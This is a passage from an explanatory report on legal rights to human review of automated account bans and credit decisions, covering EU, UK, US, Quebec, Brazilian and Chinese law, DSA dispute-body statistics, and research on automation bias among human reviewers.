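The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, held that calculating a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on the German judges' description of the facts, in which a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. If calculating the score did not count as a decision, nobody might have to explain the result, because the credit agency SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender would not know how the score was reached. Bristows' *Who is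 making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people who have never heard of it.

This reasoning also applies when software passes a case to staff with only the label "fraud". If the staff close nearly every account with that label, the label itself may count as the decision, even if another company assigned it. In that case, an employee's confirmation does not take the case outside Article 22.

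How strongly the staff rely on the software is a question of fact. A court would need to know how often they agree with it, what evidence they saw, how long they spent on that evidence and whether they could overrule the result. A high rate of agreement is not enough on its own, because employees who agree with the software 99 times in 100 may be approving everything without reading it, or the software may be right 99% of the time.

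The second case concerned explanations. An Austrian phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK's credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), and she wanted to know why she had failed the check.

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU decided that CK was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the automated decision. The company must describe the "procedure and principles" it applied, so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. Giving the person a mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling them how far different data would have changed the result may be.

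A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret has to submit that part to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). The company therefore can't refuse simply by calling its system confidential. This matters for bans because platforms reasonably worry that detailed reasons will teach abusers how to avoid detection.

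A notice that an account "doesn't follow our rules" would fall well short of this standard. An adequate explanation might tell the user that the software closed the account because of a login from another country and would otherwise have left it open.

Authorities have since applied Article 22 in several other credit disputes. According to PPC Land, an Austrian decision in September 2025 went against automated credit indicators, a German court ordered SCHUFA that November to explain individual scores, and a Berlin court ruled in August 2026 against a solar company that ran automatic credit checks on customers before visiting them.

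### The Uber drivers

The closest cases to a wrongful ban involve drivers who lost their Uber accounts. Drivers sued both Uber and a competitor, Ola, in Amsterdam. In March 2021, the district court ordered Ola to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision. As far as van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) knew, this was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation. But the court accepted Uber's claim that its own staff had decided to deactivate the drivers' accounts.

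Four of the drivers appealed. Uber had told each of them that their account was closed for fraud and the decision was final. Three of the messages gave no details of what the driver had supposedly done, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The drivers could no longer work through Uber and lost a significant part of their income, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in the drivers' favour. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that these reviews were only symbolic, so the decisions were still solely automated. It also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold the information needed to explain the decisions. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that Uber was back in court that October over its failure to comply.

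The ruling makes it much harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by saying that a person reviewed the decision, because the company must be able to show what that person did. However, the drivers had sued for information about the decisions, so they learned more about why they had lost their accounts, but winning did not reopen the accounts.

In August 2026, the AP fined Uber €824,990,000 over other deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, cites the "complete absence of human intervention" and the drivers' loss of income as the reasons Article 22 applied. The AP also found that Uber had told drivers too little about its use of automated decisions.

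The fine equals about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%. Uber disputes the fine and says its policies include human review and a way to challenge decisions (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The AP accepts that Uber has stopped the violations, so Uber's current policies do not by themselves rebut a finding about earlier years. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*).

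This route is slow for an individual driver. In 2020, the CNIL received a complaint from 171 French drivers through a human rights organisation. The case moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there, and the fine came six years after the complaint. GDPR fines go to the state, so the drivers receive nothing from the fine.

### Would Article 22 protect a banned social media user?

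A social media user who loses an account in the EU has a good argument for human review under Article 22 of the GDPR, but the CJEU has not ruled on such a case.

The user first has to establish that software alone made the decision. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles them to a copy of their data and to know whether the company used this kind of automated decision-making. If the company says a moderator was involved, the Uber ruling gives the user grounds to ask what the moderator did. The moderator's role may be difficult to prove without a regulator or a court, because only the company has the records.

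Some users can show the effect of the ban more easily than others. Someone who sells dresses through Instagram loses income, much as an Uber driver does. A person who can no longer sign in to their email, or who loses the only copies of 13 years of family photos, also has a strong case. The owner of a spare account left idle for years has a weaker one. All of them could argue that a permanent ban has a legal effect because it cancels their contract with the platform.

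In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled on a case in which X, formerly Twitter, had made Danny Mekić's account harder to find after its software wrongly connected one of his posts with child sexual exploitation. The court held that this was an automated decision and that it affected him significantly, since he used the account for his work. The court did not rule on the loss of an account, but if reduced visibility can be significant for a professional user, losing the whole account should be too. However, this is the judgment of a lower court in one country, and it gives less support to people who use an account only to keep in touch with friends.

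The platform might then rely on an exception, arguing that automated bans are necessary for its contracts because it has billions of posts to check. This argument is more convincing for a first block than for permanent closure. Consent is also a weak basis, since accepting long terms of service is hardly explicit consent to a ban by software.

The dispute over the contract exception affects when a person must get involved. If no exception applies, a person must take a real part in the decision before the ban. The contract exception lets the software ban the user first, but a person must reconsider the ban if the user asks.

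The AP treated Uber's temporary deactivations as automated decisions in their own right because drivers earned nothing while deactivated. The same reasoning could bar a platform from letting software suspend a business account on suspicion, even for a few days. A platform that needs to act within seconds would be safer with a narrower measure, such as the pause on uploads that Discord had intended.

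Article 22 entitles the user to a review, but the reviewer may confirm the ban. It also does not require the company to keep the account's contents until the review is finished. The EU's Digital Services Act has separate rules for challenging a platform's decisions.

Article 22 of the GDPR is almost useless to someone whose own AI agent has deleted their files, because no company has made a decision about them. The GDPR protects only human beings, so a company such as PocketOS could not invoke the article for itself.

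### A stricter rule for platform workers

The EU has gone further for people who find work through an app. Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The directive protects self-employed people as well as employees and has no exception for contracts or consent.

A person must be involved before a worker is blocked. The worker must also receive written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and can ask the platform to review the decision and reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or offer adequate compensation if correction is no longer possible.

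This rule adds staffing costs. If software detects at three in the morning that a thief is using a driver's account, the platform needs someone on duty who can suspend it. A large company can hire staff for this, and it suspends very few drivers compared with the number of posts a social network checks. Applying the same rule to every suspension of a social media account would be much more expensive.

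The directive covers platforms that organise work for customers, such as taxi rides and deliveries, but not people who only use a platform to find buyers. The dress seller on Instagram is therefore not covered, however much she earns there.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Drivers in a state that missed the deadline do not automatically get the new rights, because a directive binds governments and a worker generally cannot rely on it directly in a lawsuit against a private company. Until the state passes its law, a driver there must rely on Article 22 and existing employment or contract law. The European Commission can take the late state to court.

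### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. It would have turned Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It also stated that a company could rely on software alone even where a person could have made the decision.

The second change would have removed one of the best arguments against automated bans. At present, when a platform relies on the contract exception, a user can argue that an automated decision is not necessary because the platform has staff who could decide. PPC Land suggests that the Uber case would have been different under the proposed text. Uber would have found it easier to justify automatic deactivation, but drivers could still have asked for human intervention afterwards, because the proposal kept that right.

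National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted the proposal. In February 2026, the Council's presidency circulated its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the changes to the structure of Article 22 appeared to be gone. In the European Parliament, a joint draft report by two committees, published in June, also largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

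On 21 October, the Council agreed its negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The main disputes concern cookies, the definition of personal data and the use of personal data to train AI (Rudl, 2026; White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The two institutions can begin negotiating only after Parliament has decided.

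The current Article 22 therefore remains in force, and both institutions' drafts point towards keeping most of it. Other parts of the package could still affect people who challenge a ban. According to Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, a study by the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the Commission's proposal weakens workers' data protection rights. Uber drivers have used requests for their data to defend themselves, and without that data a driver would struggle to show that a review was only symbolic.

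### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with looser provisions, in force since February 2026. Companies may now make most significant decisions by software alone, even if none of the three exceptions applies. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data.

In exchange, the company must tell people about such decisions and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result, although the human normally intervenes after the harm is done. A decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement", so the British rule also tries to prevent an employee who approves everything from counting as human involvement.

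Like EU users, British users can't be sure which accounts matter enough for the right to apply, because the new law keeps the test of a legal or similarly significant effect.

### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decision-making, and companies that already use such systems must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply when software fully or substantially replaces human judgement in a "significant decision". A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the software's output, examine it alongside other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision.

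Companies must tell people about an automated decision in advance and generally let them opt out, so that a person is involved before the decision is made. A company does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

Significant decisions are those that provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or contract work, or health care. The list does not include ordinary social media, email or cloud storage accounts, so these rules give no right to human review to a Californian who loses their photos to a mistaken ban, however serious the loss.

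The rules do cover some accounts. They apply to the suspension and termination of independent contractors, which should help an Uber driver. Their definition of financial services includes deposit accounts and the transfer of funds, so a frozen payments account could qualify even though the email account attached to it does not. A video creator paid by the platform might argue that a ban ends contract work, but would have to show that they are more than a user who shares in advertising income.

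Colorado passed a similar AI law in 2024, but postponed it and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The 2024 law would have let people appeal harmful decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance, with human review where technically feasible. The new law keeps a form of human review but again applies only to listed fields, which do not include social media accounts.

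### Quebec, Brazil and China

Since September 2023, Quebec has required any business that uses personal information to make a decision exclusively by automated means to tell the person so, no later than when it announces the decision. The rule is broader than the EU's in one respect, because it has no threshold of significance and so covers a banned hobby account as well as a refused loan.

On request, the business must disclose the information it used and the main reasons and factors behind the decision. It must also let the person put their case to an employee who is in a position to review the decision. Banned users learn at once whether software decided alone, which they have trouble finding out elsewhere. The law still allows a ban to take effect before the review.

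Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of decisions that affect their interests and were made by software alone. This is again a low threshold, and a banned user should usually meet it. In 2024, the country's Superior Court of Justice applied the law to a driver excluded from a ride-hailing app. It accepted that the platform could suspend a driver immediately for serious conduct, as long as the driver could present a defence afterwards.

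Brazilian law does not require the reviewer to be a person, so a platform could answer a request for review by running another program. The law originally required human review, but the government removed that requirement, and in 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed an attempt by Congress to restore part of it.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets a person demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major influence on their rights and interests, and refuse the decision if it was made solely by automated means. The law does not specify what must happen after a refusal. The natural reading is that someone at the company must then make the decision, but the law sets no deadline and doesn't describe what powers that person needs.

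| Law | Which decisions it covers | Is a person required? | Before or after the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated, with a legal or similarly significant effect | Yes; on request under the contract and consent exceptions | Before, or after if one of those exceptions applies |
| EU, Platform Work Directive | Any restriction, suspension or closure of a platform worker's account | Yes | Before, with a review afterwards |
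| UK, 2025 Act | Solely automated, with a legal or similarly significant effect | On request | After |
| California, from 2027 | Finance, housing, education, work and health care | Through an opt-out or an appeal | Before with the opt-out, after with the appeal |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Harmful decisions in listed fields | On request, with limits | After |
| Quebec | Any exclusively automated decision using personal information | An employee able to review it must hear the person | After |
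| Brazil | Solely automated and affecting the person's interests | No | After |
| China | Automated, with a major influence on rights and interests | Implied by the right to refuse | Usually after |

Only the two EU laws generally require a person to be involved before a decision is made, and only the Platform Work Directive allows no exceptions to this. In most of the other places, a mistaken ban takes effect first, and the user must find out about the right and invoke it while the data still exists. Many people will not know to do this. In a 2026 AP survey of the Dutch public, nearly two in five did not know they had a right to human intervention, eight years after the GDPR began to apply.

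## Does the EU's system for challenging account bans work?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, lets users appeal a ban to the platform and to an independent body. Platforms have reversed tens of millions of decisions since the law began to apply to them generally in February 2024. But users who appeal a ban to an independent body rarely get a real review, because platforms seldom hand over the material needed to judge the ban.

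### From the notice to an outside ruling

Article 17 covers every company that stores material for users. Under the adopted text (Council of the EU, 2022), a company that suspends or closes an account because of the user's material must send the user "a clear and specific statement of reasons" by the day the suspension or closure takes effect. The statement must name the rule, explain how the material broke it, set out the facts, disclose any use of automated means and tell the user how to challenge the decision. Meta's notice to Camille Hanson probably did not meet these requirements, because it reportedly did not identify a post.

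Article 20 gives the user at least six months to appeal to the platform, free of charge. The platform must promptly reverse the ban if the appeal shows that the user's conduct did not justify it. It must decide "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and may not rely on software alone. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule also protects users who cannot show that the ban seriously affected them. However, "supervision" is about as vague as Meta's promise that people play a "key role" in appeals. A platform could argue that checking samples of the software's work counts as supervision. The article also does not specify how many days the platform has to answer.

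Under Article 21, the user can go to an independent dispute body without appealing to the platform first. National regulators certify these bodies, and users may choose any whose expertise and language fit the case, according to the European Commission's *DSA out-of-court dispute settlement*. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee. The body has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in complex cases, according to the Czech regulator CTU's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*. Both sides must engage in good faith, but the ruling does not bind them, so a platform can lose and keep the account closed. A user who wants an enforceable order or compensation has to go to court.

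Articles 20 and 21 apply only to services that spread users' material to the public, and they exempt most small firms. Someone who loses a private photo archive in cloud storage can therefore demand reasons but has no right to appeal under these articles. The articles also do not require a platform to keep the contents of a closed account during a dispute.

Article 23 requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal material, but only after a warning and for a reasonable period. Platforms must consider how many of a user's posts were illegal, how serious they were and, where they can tell, what the user intended. Such a suspension resembles the temporary one that the Oversight Board found missing on Instagram. But platforms based 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 on their own terms and conditions, according to the European Commission's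 *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), so Article 23 probably does not cover most bans. Article 23 also requires platforms to stop processing appeals for a time from people who keep filing manifestly unfounded ones, which should limit abuse by spammers.

### Fifty million reversals

In the two years to February 2026, users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal appeals. Platforms reversed 30% of these, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission.

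The total is weak evidence about bans, because the Commission counts removed posts, hidden posts and closed accounts together. If one appeal in a hundred were against a ban and all of those appeals failed, the overall rate would barely change.

Outside tests of the complaint systems have been less encouraging. HateAid reported illegal content to very large platforms between April 2024 and July 2025, then pursued internal complaints and outside disputes. Its report *Rights without reach* (2025) found serious deficiencies. HateAid was trying to get other people's posts taken down, but Article 20 requires platforms to offer the same kind of complaint system to banned users.

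### Why so few bans get a review

Appeals Centre Europe is a dispute body covering Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It started with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board, according to Tech Policy Press' *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*. It began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and these quickly became its largest category. By the end of March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 of these disputes and found over 5,000 eligible, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*. Platforms supplied the content it needed for fewer than 150 decisions.

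For each ban, the Centre asks the platform for the last post that allegedly broke its rules and checks the post against them. In one Dutch case, TikTok supplied a post that praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment, and the Centre upheld the suspension. In a Romanian case, the Centre found that a post TikTok had treated as hate speech did not degrade anyone from a protected group. It recommended that TikTok restore the post and remove the strike from the user's account, and TikTok did both.

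If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre can make a default decision, ruling for the user because it lacks the material needed to judge the case. The Centre can check a complaint about a harmful post that is still online by following the link, but it cannot do this for a suspended account whose posts are no longer visible.

Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts, or roughly 2%. The Centre reports that platforms sometimes say they cannot find the content, even when the user has provided all the agreed details. Others send only the short biography from the user's profile.

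In many of these cases, the platform may have had no offending post to send. Platforms had cited their account policies in most of the eligible disputes, and a ban for running a fake account may be based on logins, devices and links to other accounts. The Centre would then need to see those signals, which platforms have good reason to keep confidential. If a post did cause the ban and the platform cannot find it, the platform's own staff could not properly reconsider the ban either.

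### Three overturn rates from one set of figures

Between April 2025 and March 2026, the Centre made 10,285 decisions. After seeing the content, it upheld the platform's decision in 1,193 cases and overturned it in 1,714. The other 7,378 were default decisions. These figures support three very different "overturn rates".

| Overturn rate | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | (1,714 + 7,378) ÷ 10,285 | How often the user won, including by default |
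| 59% | 1,714 ÷ (1,193 + 1,714) | How often the Centre disagreed with the platform after seeing the content |
| 35% | About a third of fewer than 150 decisions | The same, for suspended accounts only |

Default decisions, issued when platforms fail to supply material, account for 81% of the wins behind the 88% figure. They do not show whether the platforms' original decisions were right.

The 59% figure is a better test of the platforms' judgement, but hardly any of the cases behind it involved bans. About three-quarters of the reviewed cases were complaints that a platform had left a harmful post up. The Centre overturned 63% of the decisions to leave a post up and 52% of the decisions to remove a user's own post.

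The 35% figure comes closest to what a banned user wants to know. The counts for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok add up to 45 overturned suspensions out of 132, or 34%. The Centre reviewed only 20 Instagram cases and overturned six suspensions, so a few more cases could easily change the Instagram rate.

The missing cases are a bigger problem than the small sample. The Centre reviewed 132 of 5,000 eligible disputes. The share of suspensions that were wrong could be anywhere from under 1%, if the platforms were right in all the other cases, to 98%, if they were wrong in all of them. Platforms might supply content more readily when they are confident of winning, which would make 35% too low an estimate, but nobody outside the companies can check this.

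News coverage can obscure these differences. MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025), a summary of the Centre's first report, stated that four platforms had "more than three-quarters of their content-moderation decisions overturned". According to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, the Centre had ruled on only about 1,500 disputes, a tiny fraction of the decisions platforms make.

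### Why none of these is the error rate of all bans

People who bring a dispute differ from banned users in general, so the share of disputed bans that are overturned can be much higher than the platform's error rate. If a platform closes 100,000 accounts, 2,000 of them by mistake, its error rate is 2%. Suppose one in ten of the wrongly banned users brings a dispute, but only one in 250 of the 98,000 rightly banned users does. That makes 200 cases from the first group and 392 from the second. A dispute body that judged all 592 correctly would overturn 34% of them, about 17 times the platform's error rate.

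The opposite bias is also possible. If innocent users give up after an instant refusal while professional spammers contest every ban, mistakes will be rarer among disputed bans than among all bans.

Because the Centre looks only at the last post, it may uphold a ban that depended on earlier, mistaken strikes.

Under Article 15, platforms must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. To find the error rate of bans, someone independent would have to review a random sample of closed accounts, including those whose owners never complained.

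### The cases the Centre does not accept

The Centre does not take disputes about child sexual abuse material, hacked accounts, impersonation or copyright. The first two are common in reports of wrongful bans. The Centre would not take a case from a European parent banned over a medical photo, as Mark was in San Francisco, or from someone who lost their accounts after hackers took them over, as Athenia Rodney did.

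The exclusion of child abuse material is understandable, since a private body would have to receive and store images that may be illegal to possess. But it denies this route to people facing one of the most damaging accusations a platform can make. Because of the exclusion, the 35% figure also doesn't measure how often platforms get those cases wrong.

Hacking victims have met the same obstacle in Hungary. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) reports that the state's dispute body, OPVT, rejected cases in which accounts had been suspended after a hack because it could not identify a separate decision to challenge. That reasoning works if the hacker only changed the password, but it is less convincing if the platform closed the account over something the hacker posted.

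### What platforms do with the rulings

By mid-2026, national regulators had certified nine dispute bodies in eight EU countries, and five of them had published reports. User Rights, a Berlin body, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded proceedings. Missing material inflates this figure, as it does at the Appeals Centre. In cases where User Rights expected to receive the restricted content, it made 66% of its decisions without the information it needed, and nearly all of those favoured the complainant. When it carried out a substantive legal review, it rejected the platform's assessment in 72.1% of cases.

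According to User Rights, platforms ended up handling the content as it had recommended in 64.9% of cases overall, but the rate was close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. These figures slightly overstate the platforms' compliance because they include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change.

By a stricter measure, complainants got what they asked for in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and fewer than 7% at Meta. These figures cover posts as well as accounts. Eder and colleagues are also not neutral, since two work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software. Still, a gap this large suggests that a user's chances depend heavily on which platform made the decision.

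User Rights sends the platform the complainant's explanation before ruling, and the platform can then reverse its decision immediately. Such reversals resolved 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases. The share was more than half at one platform but only around 2% at another.

Appeals Centre Europe has no consistent data on whether platforms follow its rulings. Three civil society groups won more than two-thirds of over 1,000 reviewed disputes about posts that platforms had left up, but the Centre knows of only a handful of cases where a platform complied. Article 24 requires platforms to publish the share of such rulings they implement, which should eventually let outsiders compare platforms.

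A default decision is especially weak if the platform ignores it, because it contains no finding that the ban was wrong. With a well-reasoned ruling, a user might decide that a court case is worth the cost.

### The platforms' objections

Platforms complain that the dispute bodies vary in quality. CCIA, an association of technology companies, points out that the DSA requires "necessary" expertise without defining it, so each national regulator can set its own standard. CCIA's *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) also asks for data protection and security rules, guidance on fees, and safeguards against abuse.

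The concern about fees is partly justified. A platform that loses pays the body's charges, and one that wins cannot recover its own costs from the user unless the user manifestly acted in bad faith. Many requests are inadmissible, including 4,281 of the 8,749 cases at User Rights. Bodies that depend on users choosing them could also be tempted to favour users, although the DSA forbids them from linking their members' pay to the outcome.

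YouTube sent the Appeals Centre no content during the Centre's first reporting period, and the Centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes. YouTube's main objection was privacy. A spokesperson said the Centre lacked the safeguards needed to share user data, according to *Social media platforms not cooperating on EU content disputes*. The objection may have been reasonable, but it could evidently be resolved, because the two have since signed a data-sharing agreement and YouTube has sent its first material.

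Some platforms also argue that Article 21 does not cover a suspension for repeatedly sharing content that may break the rules. The Centre disagrees, and the text supports the Centre's view. Article 21 covers the decisions listed in Article 20, which explicitly include suspending or closing an account because of what the user posted. The platforms have a stronger argument when the ban is based on a suspicious login or a linked account rather than anything the user posted.

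Austria's dispute body, RTR, reported that a complicated onboarding process for platforms hindered cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases. Platforms, dispute bodies, regulators and the Commission are now discussing common standards. In Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*, the Centre urges them to find a solution for account suspensions soon.

In *Moderation Made in Europe*, the law scholar Pietro Ortolani warns that because platforms can ignore rulings, a few dispute bodies could come to dominate and work in concert with the platforms' own complaint systems. A body that needs a platform's goodwill to get any content, or to have its rulings followed, could find it harder to stay independent.

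### What Meta has promised to change

On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made commitments by Meta legally binding. Meta has four months to implement them on Facebook and Instagram in the EU, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The commitments follow the Commission's preliminary findings of October 2025, one of which was that users could not explain why they were appealing or provide evidence.

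Meta will add a text box to its appeals and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Most of Meta's other commitments help people who report illegal posts. For example, they will be able to reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of the previous 11 to 20.

The text box and attachments remove an obstacle, but they will help only if someone who can reopen the account considers the evidence.

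Critics doubt that this will happen. Ströbele Romero (2026) writes in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that wrongful bans remain an unsolved problem and that Meta apparently uses automation to handle complaints as well as moderate posts. Repro Uncensored, an organisation that monitors online censorship, told her it had documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries. Its founder, Martha Dimitratou, said account holders described their attempts at redress under the DSA as largely unsuccessful. She wants Meta to disclose who will examine the new evidence and how automation will be used, and the Commission to press Meta for clear deadlines to lift wrongful bans.

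The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of its investigation did not mean it had found that Meta complied with all the rules on reporting content. It can open new proceedings, but it currently has none against Meta over moderation or complaint channels.

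## Do human reviewers correct the machine's mistakes?

A right to human review helps a wrongly banned user only if the reviewer notices the software's mistake. Reviewers often miss it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. This bias can lead a moderator to overlook a hijacked account because no alert appeared, or to confirm a ban because the software proposed it, even when the evidence on the screen contradicts it. The second error is the main danger in an appeal, because the software has already produced a result.

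### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee algorithms. He argued that research gives these policies little support. People follow bad recommendations and override good ones. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it, and explaining the software's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Green also sees a contradiction in asking staff to check the predictions of software that their agency adopted because it predicts better than they do.

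Green therefore thinks that oversight rules can do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can adopt software it would not trust on its own, then blame the employee who should have caught the error. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green wants agencies to show in writing that the software suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before they use it. By that standard, a platform could not excuse an inaccurate classifier by promising that staff will hear appeals.

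Much of Green's evidence comes from predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which reviewers cannot check at the time. A ban usually concerns something that has already happened, and the user may have evidence the software lacked, which can make a large difference. According to the research review *Man and machine* (2026), people given an algorithm's advice in a 2019 experiment predicted better than people without it, but worse than the algorithm alone. In a later study, some judges did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used details in the case reports that the algorithm lacked.

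Automation bias also varies with the reviewer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks that matched their normal work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. Professional moderators may therefore do better than the participants in most experiments, if their employers give them enough time.

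### Two experiments on wrong advice

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to find illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and choose the law that each one broke. A third worked without AI, a third saw a single AI suggestion with a short reason, and the rest saw AI arguments for and against applying several laws. Everyone with AI help received good advice on one illegal post and bad advice on another.

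With a single suggestion, 86.7% of people chose the right law when the AI was right, but only 46.0% did when it was wrong. With arguments on both sides, the figures were 82.0% and 74.0%. Taken at face value, these results favour the single suggestion only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. The AI may well be right less often than that in appealed cases, because wrongly banned users have more reason to appeal.

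Sekwenz and colleagues studied members of the public reporting posts, not moderators deciding whether to close accounts. They also excluded some participants for reporting harmless posts, so their results are limited evidence of how AI advice affects false accusations.

In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the figures and planted errors in them. Participants caught 82% of typing errors but 31% of those they could recognise only by applying the task's rules. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants did not help. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Every participant saw the supposed AI figures, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have done better without them.

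Moderators, too, may find some errors easier to catch than others. They should quickly see that an image flagged as abuse shows a chessboard, but they would find it much harder to clear Mark, the San Francisco father, without knowing about the nurse's request.

Reviewers may also be least likely to intervene when it would help most. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to correct the least accurate recommendations.

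### Is Meta's AI better than its staff?

If people are poor at checking software, a platform might do better to replace its human reviewers with AI. Meta claims that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes and catch 10% more violations than staff, but these figures are averages from internal tests, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation. AI had already replaced half of all requests for human review. Some employees complained that Meta was moving too fast and lacked adequate measures of performance, which Meta denies.

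To assess the claim, outsiders would need to know how many of the mistakes Meta counts are wrongful removals and how many are missed abuse. In the hypothetical test below, both of Meta's percentages are correct, but the AI removes more harmless items than the staff did.

| Invented test | Staff | AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violations caught | 200 | 220 |
| Violations missed | 60 | 40 |
| Harmless items removed | 40 | 47 |
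| All mistakes | 100 | 87 |

Meta's tools may instead have reduced both kinds of mistake. Meta says its AI caught more adult sexual solicitation violations with fewer mistakes, but it has not published a similar breakdown for account closures.

The mix of cases matters too. If the test consisted mostly of ordinary posts and spam, the AI could have a lower average error rate than human reviewers while doing worse on a small number of closed accounts. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares new systems with its "most experienced reviewers". Beating those reviewers would be more impressive than beating an average contractor, but the page does not say which group the 13% refers to.

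Meta also has not defined what counts as a mistake. *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a paper by three Meta employees (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), explains why the definition matters. If a platform counts only the decisions it reverses on appeal as mistakes, it can improve its figures by granting fewer appeals. It could instead have experts re-examine a random sample of decisions, but those experts share the platform's rulebook, training and tools, so they may repeat the original error.

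Agarwal and colleagues propose a partial check that needs no sample. When a platform reverses a removal on the original evidence, it admits a mistake, so the number of these reversals is a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. Suppose a platform aims to get no more than 3% of removals wrong, but reverses 47,000 out of 1 million. It has missed its target unless more than about 36% of those reversals were not real admissions of error. The check is theoretical, and passing it would not prove that a platform is accurate, because many wrongly banned users never appeal, or appeal and lose.

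### A second AI in place of a person

The best argument for letting a second AI system decide appeals is that it could review every case quickly, before the platform deletes anything. It would not get tired, and it could consider the user's explanation and login history as well as the material that led to the ban. If it made fewer mistakes than human reviewers, requiring a human reviewer would leave more innocent people banned.

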